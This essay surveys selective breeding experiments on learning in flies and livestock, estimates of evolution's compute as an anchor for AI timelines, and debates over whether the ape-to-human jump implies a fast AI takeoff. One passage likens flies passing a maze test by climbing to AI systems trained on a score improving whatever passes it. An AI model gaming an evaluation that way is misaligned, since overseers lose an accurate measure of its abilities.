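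Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes an experiment he ran with Tadeusz Kawecki to breed fruit flies for their ability to learn. For three hours, the flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. The researchers then offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid three to six hours later on the jelly that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter fruit in each generation, so an inborn preference for one fruit did not help, and flies that remembered which fruit to avoid left more offspring. They bred eight populations this way and kept eight control populations that were never exposed to quinine.

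From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter. They learned from a single 45-minute session, while control flies needed three to five. They still avoided the fruit three hours after training, when the control flies no longer showed a detectable effect. They also did better with apple and tomato, which had not been used during selection.

Mery distinguishes this design from ordinary breeding, in which breeders select animals by learning score alone. Here, a fly could also leave more offspring by laying more eggs everywhere, and better learning could spread only if it helped flies reproduce more than it hindered them. The experiment shows that learning can improve within a few months even when it is not the only trait that affects reproduction, as long as the environment favours it strongly and consistently.

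Selecting for learning doesn't guarantee that it will improve. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained flies to associate a smell with sugar and bred only from those that chose the correct arm of a maze both straight after training and four hours later. After ten generations, 52% of the selected flies that made a choice in the first test chose correctly, against 51% of the controls. Climbing had changed instead, with 75% of the selected flies leaving the starting chamber, compared with 52% of the controls.

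The breeder's equation explains much of this result. Hamlin and colleagues estimated a heritability of 0.07 for learning and 0.61 for climbing, so equal selection on both would change climbing about nine times as fast. A fly had to climb out of the chamber to pass, and with scores so close to 50%, many flies that had learned nothing must have passed by luck. Selection improved whatever helped flies pass the test, and AI developers face the same problem when they train on a score. A better-suited test can work. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection* reports that four lines of wasps, bred from females that chose the colour they had been trained on, learned significantly better within ten generations.

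### Rates of change in the wild

Biologists measure rates of evolution in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a million years. The chickens' weight rose at about 32,000 darwins and the oil content of the Illinois maize at about 14,000. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich, in "Rates of Evolution" (1983), found average rates of about 59,000 darwins in selection experiments, 370 in animals that had colonised new places and 0.08 in fossils.

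Gingerich's selection experiments lasted a few years, while his fossil comparisons typically spanned millions. A species that grows larger for a thousand years and then smaller for the next thousand shows no net change, so averages over long periods hide fast evolution in both directions. The 700,000-fold difference in rates therefore doesn't show that breeders select 700,000 times as hard as nature.

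Over short periods, natural selection can change an existing trait about as fast as a breeder can. David Reznick and colleagues (1997) moved guppies in Trinidad from streams with dangerous predators to streams with few. Within 11 years the fish had evolved to mature later and at a larger size, at rates of 3,700 to 45,000 darwins. But natural selection rarely favours change in one direction for long, and much of the breeder's advantage comes from keeping the same goal over generations.

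### The costs of selecting for one trait

Genes often affect more than one trait, so selecting for one trait also changes others. Suppose a second trait has the same heritability and standard deviation as the one in the worked example, and the genetic influences on the two traits have a correlation of −0.3. Each time selection raises the first trait by 8.2 units, the second falls by about 2.5, even though breeders did not select against it.

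*Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* summarises a 1998 review by Rauw and colleagues, which found that livestock from populations selected for high production efficiency appear to be at greater risk of behavioural, physiological and immunological problems. The proposed explanation is that these animals put so much energy into the selected trait that they have too little left for other demands. The paper also cites a pooled analysis of poultry studies in which selection for faster growth had a large negative effect on immune function.

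In meat chickens, muscle has outgrown the heart and lungs that supply it with oxygen. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* links this mismatch to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) lists problems in livestock including poor fertility, lameness and udder infections, which lead farmers to cull animals early. According to *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, selecting pigs for lean growth even lowered meat quality, because it favoured fearful, easily stressed animals whose altered muscle produced pale, soft meat.

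Better learning and larger brains also had disadvantages. Kotrschal's large-brained guppies had smaller guts and produced fewer young. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, cautioned against applying the conclusion to other species before anyone had repeated the experiment in them. Larvae from Mery's fast-learning flies competed less well when food was scarce. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that flies selected for learning had shorter lives, and that flies selected for long life learned almost 40% worse when young. Because the trade-off appeared in both directions, it is unlikely to have been an accident of one set of flies.

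These side effects are common but not inevitable. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* points to dairy cows and rabbits that combine high production with good health or fertility. Breeders can add health and fertility to the traits they select for, but each addition slows progress in the original trait. Chicken companies reduce this conflict by selecting for different traits in different lines. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* explains that they select male lines mainly for growth and efficiency, and female lines for reproduction as well as growth.

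### Existing variation and new abilities

Most of these gains came from reshuffling genetic variation in the starting populations. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* infers this for the guppies from how quickly their brains changed. New mutations matter more in long programmes. Flour beetles selected on pupal weight kept responding for 130 generations, and *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* gives new mutations as the best explanation for the variation that remained.

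No animal or plant breeder has produced a new kind of ability, such as language in a species that had none. Mery's control flies could already learn, and after seven training sessions they did as well as the selected flies. Natural selection had produced the nervous system that made this possible, over far more time than any breeding programme has. Breeding is therefore a better guide to further training of a pretrained model, which already has most of the relevant abilities, than to training a model from random parameters.

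## What evolution's cost implies for the cost of building AI

Unlike breeders, natural selection started from animals without brains, so the computation it used may indicate how much engineers would need to build intelligence from scratch. The estimates are enormous, and critics think they are off by many orders of magnitude.

### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that the existence of intelligent animals should make people confident of building intelligent machines, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument in steps:

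1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, without a miracle.
2. If evolution could do that, engineers can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore engineers can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on step 2. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss two ways to support it. The argument from problem difficulty is that if a blind process found a design for intelligence, such designs can't be very rare, and clever engineers should find one by some method. This argument needs separate evidence that engineers are good at finding such designs. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could rerun evolution on a fast enough computer. This argument needs an estimate of how fast the computer would have to be. Both arguments also assume that the evolution of intelligence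 on Earth wasn't a fluke.

### The computation needed to rerun evolution

A computer has to run a simulated animal's brain to test whether the animal is intelligent, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, they would have 10^24 in total. This estimate is generous because most insects are smaller than fruit flies. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied it by ten to cover all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

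To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life:

speed needed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × operations per second for each neuron

The last number is the most uncertain. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models take up to 10,000 times as many as the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons together might need only a thousandth as many as the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. Multiplying their lowest inputs gives 10^34, so the bottom of the range looks a thousand times too low.

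Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world, performed 10^16 floating-point operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, another century of progress would add about 15 orders of magnitude and just reach the bottom of the stated range.

An engineer could avoid much of the work that evolution did. A lot of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against evolving parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Intelligence also uses energy and slows maturation, so in many environments selection doesn't favour it. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, test each candidate on short tasks instead of over a whole life, and run the computer on mains electricity instead of evolving the chemistry that powers cells.

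Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such savings would come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Savings of 25 orders of magnitude would have put even most of the upper part of their range within reach of the K computer, but none of the range would have been within reach with savings of only 5. They doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

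### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Suppose that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces intelligence. Anyone who wonders about this must live on one of those planets, so they will find that evolution succeeded there. This is an observation selection effect. If Earth was that lucky, a rerun of its history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, and we could infer little from the resources evolution used on Earth about the resources needed to produce intelligence reliably.

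How much this matters depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, a question philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain the two leading rules for this reasoning. Heads creates ten people and tails creates 1,000, each in a numbered room. One of these people knows the setup and learns that her room is among the first ten.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the people who exist. Heads made a low room number certain, while tails gave it a 1% chance, so she should now think heads 100 times as likely as tails. If she also accepts the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is evidence for tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so she should think heads and tails equally likely.

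SIA strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Someone who starts out thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely should end up thinking easy evolution about 10^1000 times more likely, because it would produce so many more observers. The evidence limits how easy it could be, because if intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few observers would find, as humans do, that it took billions of years and that no aliens are in sight. Under SSA, the fact that intelligence evolved is not in itself evidence about how difficult that was, because every evolved observer would find the same.

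One reason to distrust SIA is that it supports the evolutionary argument almost regardless of what biologists discover. Another is that it implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain they live in one. Under SSA, the strength of the evolutionary argument depends on the details of the evolutionary record.

### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

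The selection effect guarantees only that each step needed for human intelligence happened once, among human ancestors. Intelligence in other lineages is therefore better evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The human and crow lines separated about 300 million years ago, yet an untrained crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

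These cases suggest that the path from a simple nervous system to complex learning does not require extraordinary luck, but the evidence has gaps. Octopus brains may work in a way that can't be extended to human level, much as a chess program can't be extended to other subjects. The shared ancestor may also have had some rare feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for comparison, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins (opsins) that a common ancestor already had. No other living lineage has reached human level, although this is weak evidence of difficulty if the first species to get there tends to crowd out its rivals.

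In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took most of Earth's habitable period to evolve. The time intelligence usually needs has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so the two are unlikely to be similar. If intelligence usually needed much less time, it should have appeared earlier on Earth. Carter therefore concluded that it probably needs far more time and that Earth was lucky.

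The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there were. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole habitable period T. If evolution completes n hard steps, one after another, within that period, the chance that it finishes by time t is

(t / T)^n

Evolution on Earth took roughly 4.4 billion of an available 5.5 billion years to produce intelligent life. If that required seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8^7, or 21%. If it required a hundred, the chance is about one in five billion. Hard steps tend to be evenly spaced on planets where evolution succeeds, so more than one is unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

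This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was, because a single step could be almost impossible without changing the timing. The separate intelligent lineages make it less likely that such a step lies between simple nervous systems and animals like crows. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SSA gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support. That is reasonable, especially since engineers don't need to repeat the origin of life or of cells.

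### Cotra's evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a forecast for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, draws on how much computation evolution took. Transformative AI (TAI) is software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train TAI with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. She estimated the compute using six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

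Her evolution anchor is the computation that all animal brains have performed since neurons appeared. She put this period at about 10^16 seconds, and the number of animals alive at any moment at about 10^21. She assumed that the typical animal was comparable to a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed about 10^4 FLOP per second. One well-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, so this allows slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. Multiplying these together gives

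10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Nematodes account for most of the total because humans were rare for most of their history. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, today's seven billion or more people perform about as much computation as all the nematodes. Cotra's figure is towards the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's stated range, which comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP over the year.

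She gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain scale that gets feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
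| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Cotra then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The evolution anchor mainly adds to the chance of late dates.

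Cotra thought it 90% likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. At 10^25 FLOP per second, animal brains perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. The comparison slightly favours AlphaStar, because jellyfish don't specialise in StarCraft, but the difference in capability is so large that it is still some evidence that engineers are more efficient.

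### Disputed corrections to the anchor

The anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects attempts to correct for this. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested using the computing power needed to run the game Minecraft, about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, or a global model of the atmosphere, about 4 × 10^13. Running either for a billion years would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible beside the anchor's 10^41. But this assumes that all 10^21 animals share one simulation. If each animal needed its own Minecraft simulation, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times the anchor.

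*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by Meandering Moose, goes much further. It argues that evolution's computation includes bodies and surroundings as well as neurons, and proposes simulating them at the level of molecules. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the estimate as 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, times a million for other life and the environment, times 10^16 seconds, which comes to 10^60 FLOP at one operation per atom per second. They consider that rate far too low and the factor of a million arbitrary. Shulman and Bostrom had already given a better reason to reject such figures: the best environment for developing intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely.

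Evolution's computation can also be estimated from energy. The researcher Ege Erdil combined the energy Earth receives from the sun with the theoretical minimum needed to erase one bit of information. After allowing for the inefficiency of real organisms, he reached about 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the energy efficiency of the human brain or the whole human body, and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. These are upper limits on the computation that took place in nature, not on the computation needed to simulate evolution, because a computer might need far more energy to simulate a storm or a forest than the real one used.

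Erdil also tried to measure the selection effect, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author) objected to making the anchor N times larger if intelligence arises on one planet in N, because running N searches side by side and picking the best is much less useful than running one search N times longer. Repeated rounds of selection have the same advantage over a single large round.

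Erdil then combined this with the hard-step model, in which the chance of success within a time T grows in proportion to T^n. The economist Robin Hanson's model of alien civilisations, which uses the fact that none are visible, suggests that about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands into space. To make success likely on a single planet, the chance would have to rise by a factor of 10^20. The search would therefore have to run longer by a factor of about

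10^(20/n)

The correction depends heavily on Hanson's model. With six hard steps, his central estimate, it is a little over three orders of magnitude. It would be 20 orders with only one step, nearly seven with three, and less than two with twelve. Ahuja and Schmidt record the correction as up to six orders, which would raise the anchor to 10^47 FLOP. Erdil also argues that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all arose in the last ten million years, because that is too short a time for a hard step.

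Other corrections would lower the anchor. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals the environment can feed, and Cotra thinks most populations were far larger than an efficient search would need. An animal's survival also depends partly on luck, while engineers can test directly for the ability they want. Cotra did not lower the anchor for these reasons, and treated them as a rough allowance for computation she had left out, such as simulating DNA.

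Nobody has measured how much a narrower objective would save. The breeder's equation implies that selecting for learning alone, instead of for a hundred equally important traits, would save about one order of magnitude. Smaller populations and cleaner tests could save more. A narrower objective alone would fall far short of Shulman and Bostrom's highest figure of 25 orders, which would probably require a different method of search, such as gradient descent.

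### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they know almost nothing about how knowledge changes the amount required, and Yudkowsky thinks this ignorance alone is enough to ruin a forecast.

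His example is Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2010. Moravec believed this would match the human brain, and expected human-level AI around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI had not been built by then.

Yudkowsky also expects a good design to need less computation than a brain. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel, while a chip can carry out a billion steps one after another in the same time. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy physics allows for its computation. If the brain is this wasteful, the computation that went into evolving it could be a very poor guide to how much an engineer needs.

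This is a strong objection to using the anchors to pick a date. It is a weaker objection to using the evolution anchor as an upper limit, because better knowledge can only reduce the computation required, and evolution succeeded with no knowledge. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, defends the report in a similar way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. Even as an upper limit, 10^41 is reliable only if Earth was not exceptionally lucky and the environment can be simulated with little computation.

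Yudkowsky expected new kinds of AI to make Cotra's projections irrelevant. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Carl Shulman replied that software progress has mostly depended on available computing power, because researchers fairly quickly find the best algorithms for a given amount of it. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute six years after the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that AI had advanced much as Cotra assumed, through more computing power and steadily better methods, without the break Yudkowsky had predicted.

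Her median date nonetheless looked about twenty years too late. Alexander attributes most of the error to her assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually improved by about 200%. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the 2050s were too late, but mostly not for the reason he gave.

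### Comparing the anchor with today's training runs

The largest training runs used about 10^26 FLOP in 2025, by the expert estimate quoted at the start. The evolution anchor is 10^41, so it is larger by

10^41 / 10^26 = 10^15

or fifteen orders of magnitude. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second, a run of this size matches ten seconds of animal evolution. Using Shulman and Bostrom's stated range in place of Cotra's figure gives a gap of between 12 and 25 orders.

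Developers are far from being able to match the compute evolution used, but they probably won't have to, because models trained with far less can already do a great deal. Alexander, citing the evaluation group METR, wrote in early 2026 that AI systems were handling tasks that take people hours and were close to handling tasks that take a day. The argument that useful AI must wait for 10^41 FLOP is no longer credible.

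Language models learn from human writing, so gradient descent is not necessarily 10^15 times as efficient as natural selection. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32. About 10^11 people have ever lived, so human thought adds up to something like 10^35 FLOP. Adding all of it to a model's training compute would shrink the gap between evolution's compute and the model's from fifteen orders of magnitude to six. This overcounts, since most thoughts were never written down, but it also leaves out the computation needed to evolve the brains that had them. Including that as well would close the gap entirely.

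The figure for the final run also excludes the failed runs and smaller experiments that taught developers how to train the model, whereas the evolution anchor includes every animal that died without descendants. If experiments used a hundred times as much compute as the final run, counting them would reduce the gap to thirteen orders of magnitude. Counting the researchers' own thinking could add even more. For a million researchers, 32 years of brain activity each would add 10^30 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as the final run.

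Even if building AI took as much compute as evolution did, that might not delay it for very long. According to Alexander's figures, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, has been growing 10.7-fold a year. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would cover the eighteen orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the evolution anchor in about seventeen and a half years, by around 2038. But spending on chips probably can't keep growing at its recent pace for that long, and methods that reduce the compute needed to train language models might not reduce the compute needed to simulate evolution.

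## Whether the step from apes to humans predicts a sudden step in AI

Evolution also offers evidence on whether AI will improve steadily or in leaps. Animals had nervous systems for more than half a billion years before any species invented writing. Yet one line of apes came to dominate the planet within about six million years of separating from the chimpanzees. If a modest change to an ape's brain could make that possible, a modest change to an AI system might also produce a large jump in ability.

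### The argument for a jump

The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brain processes information rather than its size. Organ size can change quickly under strong selection, so if a bigger brain had been enough, evolution from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative of our ancestors, to humans would probably have taken much less time.

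In a later written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued that small changes to a mind can bring many new abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change. He reasoned that natural selection can add only so many genes in a few million years, so the change in design from apes to humans must have been fairly small. Yet early humans survived by chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same kind of brain could later design nuclear power stations.

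Yudkowsky also argues that better thinking continued to benefit human ancestors as their brains evolved. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with fewer neurons, and further thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink, just as a household with enough light spends less when bulbs become more efficient. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better processing must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky admits that this argument gives almost no information about the size of the benefit. He also thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, in which case some of the steady progress came from stronger selection.

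### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI on human feedback, wrote the most influential reply. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects a gradual one. His argument about apes has four steps:

1. A search makes steady progress on whatever it selects for, but other abilities can change abruptly.
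2. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees that were better at science, technology or building up shared knowledge, so simple changes that would have improved these abilities lay unused.
3. Developers select AI systems for usefulness at every stage, so they will adopt such changes early, while the systems are still weak.
4. AI should therefore become more useful steadily, without a leap like the one from apes to humans.

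Christiano gives two reasons for the second step. Natural selection favours what helps an animal reproduce now, even if another skill would do far more for its distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while the benefits of human intelligence go largely to groups. Someone who passes on a useful technique may gain very little from doing so.

Mery's experiment on fruit flies gives this step of the argument some support, because selection brought out a potential for learning that the flies' usual environment had not. The evidence is indirect, though, since nobody has bred an animal for culture.

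Christiano predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% he cited in 2021, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

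### Whether apes missed an easy improvement

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo turned Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and Ngo put the chance of a yes at 50%. The second is whether developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems, and he put that at 30%. If Christiano's argument needs a yes to both and the two are independent, it has a 15% chance of holding. A commenter made nearly this calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that after so many levels of argument he was no longer confident that these were the right questions.

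Ngo considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He gives 45% to Christiano's, that selection did not directly favour it, and 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for animals without human-level abilities in other areas. The remaining 40% goes to the possibility that culture is not much use until a species is already good at thinking and cooperating. Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest why. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of

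1 / (1 − p)

individuals before it is lost. That is 10 individuals when p is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. A slightly better memory could therefore make culture far more valuable, and progress would speed up abruptly even if a breeder had been selecting for culture all along. One commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might cross the threshold long before building a house does, which would spread the jump out.

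Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that Ngo's second question misses the point, because the argument depends on what a search selects for, not on how much foresight it involves. Natural selection was myopic. Culture did little to increase the number of children an individual had, so it was not selected for. Developers could have as little foresight as evolution and still make steady progress, provided they kept judging their systems by usefulness. Shah compared this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly. The student's ability in algebra would improve suddenly, but only because the student had been working on something else before.

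Ngo suggested a thought experiment that isolates the disagreement, in which breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they succeed. Shah expects the monkeys would improve much more smoothly than human ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking they would not. Nobody can run this experiment, and human evolution, the only example available, is consistent with both views.

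### Whether developers miss easy improvements

Ngo's doubts about developers are harder to dismiss, because AI researchers have overlooked a powerful idea before. They largely abandoned neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critique *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted that it could do so much for chimpanzees.

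The effect of overlooking an idea depends on whether more computing power makes the idea more or less useful. A hand-written rule about chess becomes less useful as computers get faster, because the machine can find the right move by brute calculation. But a method for using more chips well matters more as chips become plentiful. If researchers discover such a method late, they can immediately apply it to far more compute than existed when they could first have found it, so the jump is larger. Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved from ideas that matter less as compute grows towards ideas that matter more.

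Developers also can't train directly for everything they want. GPT-3 was trained to predict text, and its makers hoped that broader abilities would follow. Abilities outside the training objective can appear suddenly, as they did when humans evolved from apes. Christiano accepts that this often happens within a training run, but says nothing similar has happened to the field as a whole. His reply holds if developers notice new abilities quickly and release new versions often, but it is weaker for abilities that nobody thinks to test for.

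### Yudkowsky's answers

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky conceded that progress towards general intelligence should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it. He also found it very plausible that AI would become general while still simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But neither point shows that progress would be gradual in the years that followed. Developers could give such a system 100 times as much compute, and it might already write code or handle large bodies of data far better than early humans could.

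Yudkowsky mainly objects that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then explains away the exceptions. He argues that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have less than 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the human brain's machinery but are not even a tenth of the way to being able to reach the Moon. Similarly, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, used mostly familiar techniques but broke the trend in playing strength.

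Christiano answered that jumps are common for individual projects but rare at the leading edge of a well-funded field, where others have already taken the easy gains. He said Go improved quickly because a large laboratory took over from programmers working alone or in small groups. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before the most powerful systems arrived, which would leave little room for a similar jump. Yudkowsky replied that investors often back the wrong projects. Many people were investing in transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and many companies in software when about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo.

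The two also disagreed about AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron leads on average to k more. Starting from a thousand neutrons, after 10,000 rounds there would be

- fewer than one if k = 0.999
- about 22 million if k = 1.001

A tiny change in the pile therefore makes an enormous difference to the result. But the speed depends on how long each round takes, and neutrons complete a round in a small fraction of a second. If a round of AI research took a month and brought a gain of 0.1%, doubling would take 58 years. The analogy shows that a threshold can exist, but not that AI would cross it quickly.

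Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when the two were contributing about equally, with progress doubling in perhaps a year, then six months, then three. He compared this to culture, which must have overtaken genetic evolution when the two were equally fast, rather than when culture was already vastly faster. Yudkowsky asked when in human prehistory that happened. Christiano's point is mathematically correct, but the shift could still look instantaneous on evolution's timescale.

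### Pope's argument from culture

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns all its life but passes only its genes to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives more than 1.2 billion updates per generation. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of them, it adds more than 100,000 updates for each step of genetic evolution. He therefore argues that progress was bound to accelerate enormously once people could pass on what they had learned.

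AI developers have no such reserve. They put most of their compute into training one large model, rather than training millions of small ones and deleting them. Pope doubts that OpenAI spent as much compute on tuning GPT-4's design as on the final training run, so reusing it would at most have doubled the total. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data, but he claims that the human example is no evidence for one.

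People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and they made stone tools. Most of the later growth in human power must therefore have come from accumulated knowledge, which supports Pope's argument. Yudkowsky had already considered this possibility in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he argued that individual intelligence matters too, because chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly between brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubted that humans had exhausted the gains from sharing knowledge, since people can't copy skills directly from one brain to another the way AI systems could.

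Jan Kulveit disputes the biology in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Animals pass on more than genes in many ways. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make the same one, which could help it learn by imitation. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that other species did not do much more of it.

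Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been a specific discovery, such as symbolic language, that made it worthwhile to pass on much more knowledge. Such a discovery is more like finding a short piece of code than widening a channel, and it could cause a sudden jump in AI too. A commenter replied that without symbolic language, none of the channels animals use can carry much general knowledge about the world. This reply defends Pope's bottleneck argument, but it also makes language the kind of sudden discovery Kulveit had in mind.

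Kulveit also doubts that AI training is free of the bottleneck. A user could explain something new to GPT-4, but the explanation did not carry over to a new chat window. What a model learns in one conversation is lost unless someone saves it or trains on it, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

### Learning within a life

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, rejects the comparison for a different reason. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares evolution to the engineers who write the code, the human genome to that code, a person's learning to the training of a model, and an adult to the trained model. On this view, millions of years of brain evolution correspond to decades of research, and a single training run corresponds to one childhood.

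Byrnes defends this by arguing that automated search suits programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run but work on fairly simple principles, so people have designed them directly and left only details such as the number of layers to automated search.

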